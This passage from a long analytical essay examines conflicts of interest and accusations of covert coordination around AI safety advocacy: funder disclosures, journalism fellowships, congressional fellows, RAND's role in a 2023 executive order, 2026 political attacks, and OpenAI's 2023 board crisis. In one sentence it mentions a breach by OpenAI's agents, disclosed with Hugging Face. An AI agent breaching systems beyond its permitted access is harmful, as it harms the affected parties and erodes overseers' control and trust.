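But the section was only two sentences long, and it didn't say how the ties had affected the decision or what anyone had done about the conflict. Elsewhere on the page, Open Philanthropy said it considered OpenAI one of the two organisations best suited to such a partnership, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. The page doesn't say whether those two were consulted, or whether Karnofsky took part in approving a grant that gave him a board seat. The page also presented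 "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage that would help communication.

The ties grew more important afterwards. The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, now married to Daniela Amodei, works there too, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports. A disclosure written in 2017 couldn't have mentioned Anthropic, which didn't exist yet. Disclosure pages gradually become misleading if no one updates them.

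Five months after the OpenAI page appeared, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships by default and removed most of its earlier disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that it kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. It said it made the change because its thinking about what was important to share had developed, and because some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees.

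The privacy concern is real, because an engagement involves two people and one of them may not work for the funder. But the funder could have disclosed the tie without identifying either person. A grant page could state that the investigator has a close personal tie to a senior employee of the recipient, and that someone without such a tie reviewed the case. The policy's other argument is that refusing every grant that involved a personal connection would mean passing over some of the best opportunities. That is a good reason to allow such grants, but it doesn't justify keeping the connections from the public.

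### The largest funder's rules today

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* sets fairly demanding internal rules. Grant investigators keep a list of their relevant relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The list includes family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can be telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list, and must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse.

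The penalty for failing to disclose a conflict is mild; it "may be considered a performance issue". Staff face no penalty for disclosing too much, which is sensible. However, outsiders can't see the lists or the remedies, so they can't tell how well people follow the policy. A rejected applicant can't find out that the investigator was a close friend of a rival who got the money. Since a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, very few people may know about a tie when the organisation commits the money.

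The current policy also has a section on nonprofit boards that was missing from the 2025 summary, published when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. The section generally discourages staff from joining boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead. A director owes loyalty and confidentiality to the organisation, which can conflict with deciding whether to fund it. Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI would be hard to reconcile with this advice, although the policy still allows board service under certain conditions.

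### Journalists and the Tarbell Center

The most public dispute over disclosure concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a charity that pays reporters. Its one-year fellowship consists of three months of training and nine months in a newsroom. The center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Host newsrooms have included Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review.

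Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million given to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work, gave 8%, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave $150,000, or about 0.6%.

That last, small gift led to a dispute over a news story. In October 2025, NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, about subpoenas the company had sent to at least seven of its critics. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the story mentioned the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the work. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection.

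OpenAI was right about the note. A reader of a story about a company's treatment of its critics would want to know that one of those critics had helped to fund the reporter's salary. Tarbell names its donors on its website, but few people reading an NBC article will look there. An organisation can easily mistake publishing a tie somewhere for telling the audience about it. NBC followed the rule only after a complaint.

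OpenAI didn't show that the story was wrong. Tani reports that the company was frustrated by the funding, not the reporting. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, found it telling that OpenAI hadn't addressed the findings.

*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, made a broader complaint. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and that many of the angles were popular with advocates. It also noted that NBC had announced large layoffs a month after taking on a fellow whose salary somebody else paid. But it didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same subject, so its figures can't separate the donors' influence from ordinary news judgement. Journalists without a grant also write about deepfakes, self-harm and the energy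 that data centres use, and the Washington Examiner conceded that negative headlines attract more readers.

Tarbell gave much the same answer to both complaints. Crosson said a strict firewall separates the funding from the journalism, fellows and their newsrooms have total autonomy, and Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Tarbell also says it chooses applicants for their journalistic ability and understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. People at NBC, Bloomberg and the publisher of The Verge told Tani that fellows take instructions from the newsroom's editors. Coefficient Giving said it is not involved in coverage decisions. Tani added that some of the fellows' stories had been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic, which fits what Tarbell says.

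Comparable programmes make similar promises. Report for America's *Fundraising Guidelines* give host newsrooms full control over stories and donors none, and Poynter, a journalism institute, publishes the names of donors who give it $50,000 or more. But Report for America mainly supports local news, while Tarbell's fellows all cover one subject, on which its largest donor has a strong view.

A firewall around stories also can't remove influence over who writes them. Tarbell interviews applicants before newsrooms do and trains fellows before they start work, and donors choose to fund more reporters to cover AI rather than school boards. The donors may well be right, and the stories may all be accurate, but the mix of news changes. A line at the foot of each fellow's articles naming Tarbell and its main funder would take little effort to add and would let readers take this influence into account.

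Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, has more exact rules than the fellowship's critics usually mention. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* promises a disclosure whenever Transformer reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company. Transformer's article about the Anthropic employees' wealth followed the policy by naming Coefficient Giving, in a parenthesis, as Transformer's primary funder. But the policy covers only romantic and financial relationships, and states that reporters will not disclose friendships. Many people in the field know one another socially, so this exception leaves many ties undisclosed. Coefficient Giving asks its staff about close friends but does not disclose the answers.

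The sums have grown since the dispute. In October 2026 Tarbell pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, some of it in grants to whole newsrooms (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the US public broadcaster NPR, which was to receive another $250,000 separately (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). A note about one reporter's salary would not disclose grants like these, because they support a programme and everyone who works on it.

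AI companies pay for media too. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, reportedly for a sum in the low hundreds of millions of dollars (Semafor, *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem*, 2026). That is many times what Tarbell has received in total. The purchase makes OpenAI's indignation look selective, though viewers know who owns the show.

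### Philosophers and AI companies

In a 2026 open letter, a group of philosophers called on philosophy journals to require authors to disclose ties to AI companies. They warned that industries had often shaped scientific research to protect their interests. The letter quickly drew more than 150 signatures.

*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about the letter from the blog Open Questions, argues that funding matters even though readers can check a philosophical argument without knowing who paid for it, because they can't see what the author chose to leave out. A philosopher may ask convenient questions, or spend pages on weak objections and a sentence on strong ones. A company can also shape a debate without corrupting anyone by paying philosophers who already sincerely hold helpful views to publish more. The same argument applies to a foundation that funds people who sincerely worry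 about AI, and it explains Tarbell's influence better than the suspicion that donors dictate stories.

The essay supports disclosure but argues that the letter goes too far in places. The letter would have authors disclose close personal relationships with company employees, which the essay considers too broad. It also calls for disclosures on articles already in print and suggests that journals might retract papers whose authors failed to disclose, though the essay considers a correction enough. It would be unfair to penalise people for breaking a rule that didn't exist when they published, but asking them to add the information now is more reasonable. Open Philanthropy did the opposite in 2017, when it took down old disclosures.

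The author also argues that industry money is a minor source of bias in philosophy, because most philosophers who write about AI are critical of it and journals prefer criticism. Grants from foundations with political aims worry him more. The letter's disclosure rule already covers part of this concern, since authors should disclose all outside funding, which would include grants from Coefficient Giving as well as from OpenAI. He ends by disclosing that a grant from the PPE Research Consortium and the John Templeton Foundation supported the essay. Some philosophy journals already require such statements and can refuse a paper that doesn't comply, so the rule is *written* for their authors but only *stated* for everyone else in the profession.

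## Accusations of covert coordination in Washington

Since 2023, journalists, senators and White House officials have accused AI safety advocates in Washington of secretly carrying out a joint plan, a more serious charge than having an undisclosed tie that could bias one person's advice. The rule against covert coordination forbids people from working together towards a shared goal while hiding the alliance from anyone entitled to know about it. Hardly any advocate would defend doing that, so the argument is mostly about whether it has happened.

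### What would prove a hidden plan

Critics often treat four different situations as if they were one.

| Situation | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared funder | Two think tanks take grants from Open Philanthropy | Grant records |
| Shared beliefs | Researchers at both think AI could cause a catastrophe | Their published work |
| Open coalition | Both sign a letter that names its organisers | The letter |
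| Hidden joint plan | They agree on what to tell Congress, then pose as independent | Proof of the agreement and of the concealment |

Evidence of an agreement might include instructions, messages between the participants or a payment that depends on a particular recommendation. Concealment might involve a false denial or a request to keep the alliance quiet. The people who weren't told must also have been entitled to know, as a senator is when two supposedly independent experts who advise him are working together. A coalition can still hold its strategy meetings in private, as nearly every lobby does.

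Similar recommendations are weak evidence of a secret agreement, because a funder that picks people who already agree with it will get similar recommendations without asking for them. Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 10% chance that two think tanks have a secret agreement, and then finds that both recommend that the government license AI. If both would recommend this 90% of the time with an agreement and 80% of the time without one, she should raise her estimate only to 11%. Suppose instead that she obtains an email in which someone seems to tell one of the think tanks what to say to Congress. If such an email would surface 20% of the time with an agreement and 1% of the time without one, she should raise her estimate from 10% to 69%.

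### Horizon's fellows

Politico brought the accusation to a wide audience. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

Horizon pays the fellows instead of their host offices. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022, and Horizon's founders began the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they had their own legal entity. Three fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators who were helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced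 AI.

The host office supervises a fellow's work. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior staff. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said Horizon didn't direct fellows to particular offices, had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows.

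One document, Open Philanthropy's August 2022 description of the fellowship, fits badly with these answers. It said candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks" would be considered. It also said that ideological diversity was welcome and that candidates weren't expected to hold any particular worldview, so it wasn't a test of belief. But it told applicants what the funder cared about, and Horizon's later page about the fellowship left out the wording about shared interests.

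The fellows also had a chance to shape laws. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that they would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, because he thought fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funders want particular policies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide its involvement.

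The public record supports Skaggs only in part. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, and Open Philanthropy described the programme on its own site. But Zwetsloot didn't answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent since the first grant. Answering these questions would have made the arrangement look less secretive. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

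Some critics suspected a plan to help AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licences would entrench the leading companies. But Jack Clark of Anthropic had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners", which doesn't fit well with a joint plan to benefit Anthropic through licensing. Levine said that the funder and its grantees weren't motivated by money, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

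Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Later in 2023, Politico reported that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were funding some of the association's AI fellows. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) had already described a similar arrangement at the White House science office. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salary of a man who became the office's chief of staff. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Horizon's main funder was a foundation with no product to sell, which makes its conflict milder than Google's. But Stretton's objection applies to all of these programmes, and pointing to the others doesn't answer it.

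By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Washington Examiner found two whose published profiles mentioned work on export controls for AI chips, a policy many effective altruists support. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill on chip exports. Banks's office wouldn't say whether the fellow had helped, and many Republicans who worry about China want such controls without prompting. A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of both effective altruism and export controls. This reporting documents a shared funder and, for some fellows, shared beliefs, but no instructions to fellows from Horizon or its funders.

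### RAND and the executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of certain powerful AI models to report their training and safety tests to the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped write it. According to Senator Ted Cruz's summary of the story in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), RAND senior scientist Jeff Alstott and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" drafts, especially for the reporting rules. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

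RAND didn't deny that it had helped. Its president, Jason Matheny, had told an internal meeting that October that RAND's work had informed an executive action expected the following week. But some employees worried that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism's ideas, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023). An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation". Partisan sites such as Liberty Nation repeated the phrase.

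RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that the organisation exists to do research and share it (DailyAI, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order*, 2023). He had said earlier that strict guidelines stop funders from influencing RAND's analysis. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, Sella Nevo, who ran a research centre at RAND, said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do" and complained about Politico's "conspiratorial tone".

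Nevo was right that drafting policy is ordinary work for a think tank. Politico revealed who had supplied the drafts, but the proposals themselves weren't secret. By Cruz's own account, the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made in Senate testimony on 19 September, about six weeks before Biden signed it. Nevo added that the order's provisions on protecting model weights were already part of voluntary commitments that the White House had announced months earlier.

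An email from Alstott comes closer to evidence of concealment. In April 2023 he sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations funded by the founder of eBay. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Hiday said this was because the document wasn't final. That would explain keeping a draft private, though publishing it would have let other experts challenge the proposal while Congress was still deciding. The email shows that Alstott lobbied discreetly, but not that an alliance was hidden from the staffers, who had received the plan, although it is unclear whether they knew who funded RAND.

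The grant records don't prove an agreement either. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates a gift of $10.5 million to October 2023, the month of the order. The funder let Matheny decide how to spend the money, though the timing could make the gift look like a reward. Open Philanthropy had probably chosen someone whose judgement it already trusted, so it had little need to give him orders.

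Bordelon described the problem in much the same way when Schreckinger interviewed him. He understood that Open Philanthropy's grants often came with few conditions beyond a subject to work on. He said critics of the movement mostly accepted that its members believed what they said about AI. He worried that so much money on one side made experts who doubted the danger reluctant to criticise the movement on the record, until think tanks were all repeating the same thing. This criticism is more serious than the suggestion of a plot, because it would hold even if every grant were public and nobody had ever given an instruction.

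### Senator Cruz's letters

In September 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, followed up on these reports with a formal demand that Matheny explain RAND's part in the order and name everyone who had worked on it. He also asked for the names of RAND staff whom other organisations had paid since January 2021. That request was reasonable, because the answer would have shown who was paying for the advice.

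Cruz was less careful in the rest of the letter. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, though its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust, although VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end in December 2023. He also tied the executive order to what he saw as a campaign to censor social media. RAND had researched disinformation for the Department of Homeland Security, but Cruz inferred that this work served a wider censorship campaign.

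In a series of letters to federal agencies that year, Cruz argued that AI fellows on loan to the government might be serving their organisations' funders. Documents the Washington Examiner later obtained show who paid for one such appointment. While working in the Biden White House, Matheny had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that relied almost entirely on Open Philanthropy. According to the documents, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not the funder, covered his salary. Buchanan went on to help design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. He said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that his ties didn't mean donors had dictated his views.

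In his best-known letter, sent to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024, Cruz argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, lists GovAI's comments on American policy, its appearance at a Senate forum and its staff's meetings with policymakers in Washington. GovAI was also about to host a conference in San Francisco with the UK's AI Safety Institute. Cruz took much of this from GovAI's annual report.

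These activities could count as political under the act, but it is harder to show that someone carried them out for a foreign principal. The letter confuses principal and agent by calling GovAI a foreign principal and then demanding that GovAI register, although the duty to register falls on the agent. A stronger version would say that GovAI's American subsidiary, or its staff on visits to Washington, acted on instructions from the British parent. The letter hints at this when it describes the subsidiary as a shell with a "virtual office". It also mentions research collaborations and the joint conference with the British government, but no government order or payment. Working with a government agency at a publicly announced event, such as the conference, is open coalition work.

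Coulter reported for Reuters that GovAI said it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department didn't immediately comment when FedScoop asked, according to *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Neither GovAI nor RAND is publicly known to have been ordered to register or penalized.

### David Sacks and OpenAI's subpoenas

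The next accusation came in October 2025, when David Sacks, at the time President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that it had no reason to harm them. Sacks has since widened the charge, and now describes organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

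The funding behind this phrase is real. Coefficient Giving pays for much of the field, and many of its grantees want regulation. Sacks's critics have mostly answered a different claim, that companies invented the danger to help themselves. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or higher. He also points out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can still conceal an alliance. Sacks's charge fails because a common funder and a common opinion don't show that an alliance exists.

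OpenAI also suspected coordination and could investigate it through a lawsuit. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company's conversion into a more conventional business, and OpenAI subpoenaed its critics during the case, as NBC News reported in October 2025. One subpoena went to Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation and had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the brief raised questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk.

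It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether Musk, a rival billionaire, was secretly paying for Encode's legal intervention. If he was, that would have met the test for a hidden plan. But the evidence for suspecting it was thin. Musk had helped to fund the Future of Life Institute years earlier, and Encode had publicly agreed with him. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that it had no funding from Musk and no communications with him to hand over. He objected that OpenAI had also demanded Encode's private messages about a California AI safety bill, which had little to do with Musk. Other recipients called the subpoenas intimidation. There is no public evidence that Musk directed Encode, and small nonprofits had to find lawyers to answer a suspicion based mainly on public agreement with Musk.

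### The September 2026 campaign

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI that spread very widely. Within days, Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk had called for some way to slow AI development. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump described the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. In February, during a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already accused effective altruism of using sanctimonious rhetoric to "strong arm the United States military into submission", a remark that Forlini quotes.

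These statements mostly attack effective altruists' beliefs, which are no secret. A memo that circulated in the White House later that month came closer to alleging a plot. According to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House wrote the memo. It said effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it listed their ties, including Daniela's marriage to Karnofsky. It also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without connecting any of them directly to Amodei.

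The marriage and the early links between Anthropic and Open Philanthropy are real. But the memo exaggerated Amodei's place in the effective altruism movement, which Ord and MacAskill founded. Its claim of a joint political project was an inference from family, friendship and money. Amodei has said he isn't a member of the movement. His sister told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme" at the company.

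Those denials may be literally true, but they leave out a lot. Scribner cites Time magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. Rejecting a label when asked about those ties comes close to playing them down, on the scale of concealment that Jimenez and Habryka's dialogue implies. Anthropic could have said that many of its founders' friends and early backers were effective altruists and that the company doesn't take direction from the movement, and the memo would then have revealed much less.

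The movement also had critics outside the ranks of Trump's allies. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), writing from the left, argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the philosophy had given Silicon Valley's elite an excuse for hoarding wealth.

### The dispute over "Pacing the Frontier"

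The most detailed claim of a hidden plan concerns a letter that AI company employees signed in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow progress deliberately. The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported its release on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more people signed afterwards.

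In October the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, called the letter part of a premeditated effort by effective altruists. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, starts with the timing. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach by OpenAI's agents. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who had both received donations from Anthropic, introduced AI bills. The letter followed on 28 July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped with it.

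Wang then traces the nonprofits' connections. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the effective altruism forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had taken $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Steven Adler, the other leader, worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and gave money to a political committee funded largely by Anthropic through another group. Encode's donors include funders of AI safety.

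Some of these links are informative, such as Hedley's long involvement in effective altruism, which matters to readers who want to know who helped organise the letter. Others are very weak, since Hedley joined Longview in 2024, well after the Future Fund had collapsed, and the Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological progress. None of the links shows an agreement to exploit the Hugging Face incident.

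The letter's organisers also did not conceal who was behind it. Wang's own article quotes the letter's acknowledgement of "organizational support" from both nonprofits, and the organisers published the signatories' names. A letter with more than a thousand signatures from competing companies probably took longer than a week to arrange, so some of the work may well have begun before the incident, but preparing a public letter in advance is ordinary campaigning. Obernolte could introduce his bill so quickly because it was a revised version of an existing one.

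The list of signatories makes a plot led by Anthropic or the movement less likely. It includes Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who would all have had to join the plot or be fooled by it. Wang also overstates the request when he writes that the letter called on the government to slow AI down. The letter asked only for the means to do so. Some signatories did want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that the world must coordinate to slow the race.

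Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with no obvious partisan motive, made a similar claim about Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised group of people worried about AI before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the group helped him stage his resignation. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. Getting help with a resignation letter doesn't make it insincere. But if friends helped him with publicity, reporters should have said so, since many of them presented him as a programmer who had become alarmed at work.

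### The same accusation in reverse

AI safety advocates have accused their critics of covert coordination too. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after Coxon's resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups backed by the AI industry. Johnston isn't a neutral observer, since he runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas.

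Johnston's evidence has much the same weakness as Wang's. People who oppose regulation would have reacted to the same news in the same week without anyone telling them to. Johnston also chose accounts because they were spreading the argument, so his selection partly produced the pattern he found. To his credit, he reported that some of the busiest critics had no known connection to the industry.

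A later investigation in the same publication, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found something closer to a hidden plan. It reported in November that companies or groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, some of them attacks on "AI doomers". The investigation inferred most of these payments. Most of the posts didn't mention payment, but one did, and it named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If the payments happened as described, readers were entitled to know about them.

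### Whether openness would have prevented the backlash

In 2023, Habryka predicted a "McCarthy-esque" reaction to hidden alliances, and he was partly right. The White House memo lists people by their relatives and associates, and Wang treats an old forum account as a sign of membership. But no official purge or blacklist of effective altruists is publicly known, and the campaign's main target was the head of a large company already in dispute with the administration.

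The evidence is against Habryka's expectation that secrecy would cause the reaction. The accusers relied heavily on information that people had published themselves. Cruz quoted GovAI's annual report, and Wang used forum profiles, donor lists and the letter's own acknowledgements. More openness would have given them more to quote. The administration also had reasons to attack that did not depend on secrecy. According to Forlini, opponents of regulation were using the culture war to discredit fears about AI before those fears turned into laws. The administration was worried about China and the stock market. Ngo would add that the movement had become powerful enough to be worth attacking.

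Openness would probably have made more difference to people who weren't already hostile. In December 2023 VentureBeat published a respectful article about a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft. Days later its reporter learned that all five authors had strong connections to effective altruism and that Open Philanthropy had helped fund the work. The reporter then wrote a second article, regretting that the first had missed these ties. The researchers could have avoided the second article by mentioning the ties in the interview.

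The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public about AI. A Politico poll cited by Forlini found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Concern appeared to grow after the campaign began, though Coxon's warning and the company heads' statements may explain the increase.

No court, agency or congressional committee is known to have found that AI safety advocates coordinated secretly, and nobody is known to have been penalised for it. The general rule against covert coordination is therefore only *stated*. The lobbying and foreign-agent laws are the nearest *written* versions, and they leave most of the disputed conduct to the advocates' own judgement.

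## Legitimate procedure and the removal of Sam Altman

The four directors who removed Sam Altman from OpenAI in November 2023 told almost nobody about their decision until they had carried it out. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and the removal remains the best-known case of AI safety advocates using formal power over an AI company. Altman had his job back within five days. Under the rule of legitimate procedure, people who hold such power should decide by steps that are fair as well as lawful, and the directors met some parts of this rule much better than others.

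### A board with a duty to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. It needed much more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investment and pay out limited profits. The nonprofit's board kept control of both. In *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, Confino (2023) explains that investors had no seats on this board and couldn't vote its members out, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. Microsoft had invested $13 billion on these terms. OpenAI's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty", meaning its legal obligation to act in another's interest, "is to humanity". The public couldn't vote on the board's members either, so nobody outside the board could easily correct its mistakes.

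David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk that nonprofit directors owe their organisation care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He said they oversee the executives without managing the organisation themselves. Choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their main tasks, and they may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission.

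OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board act without notice and remove any director, including the chairman, with or without cause, according to a Wired article that AIPressRoom reposted. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; and three independent directors, who didn't work for OpenAI. The independent directors were Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority required four votes, so these three needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman.

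### The evidence against Altman

McCauley had joined the board in 2018 feeling "cautiously optimistic" about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. But the structure could work only if the executives kept the directors informed. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not knowing much (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

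*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives more serious examples. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant its profits wouldn't reach OpenAI's investors. Altman said he didn't benefit from the fund.

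Sutskever had his own complaints, which he described in a sworn pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures from the board made it feasible. He then approached Toner, and after some discussion one or all of the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots.

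Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman, and he wrote its three independent directors a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

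### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, The Verge (2026) reported. They dismissed him at a virtual meeting the next day. Brockman, the chairman, didn't know about the meeting, although a chairman usually decides when a board meets. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. They expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, heard about Altman's dismissal a minute before the public did.

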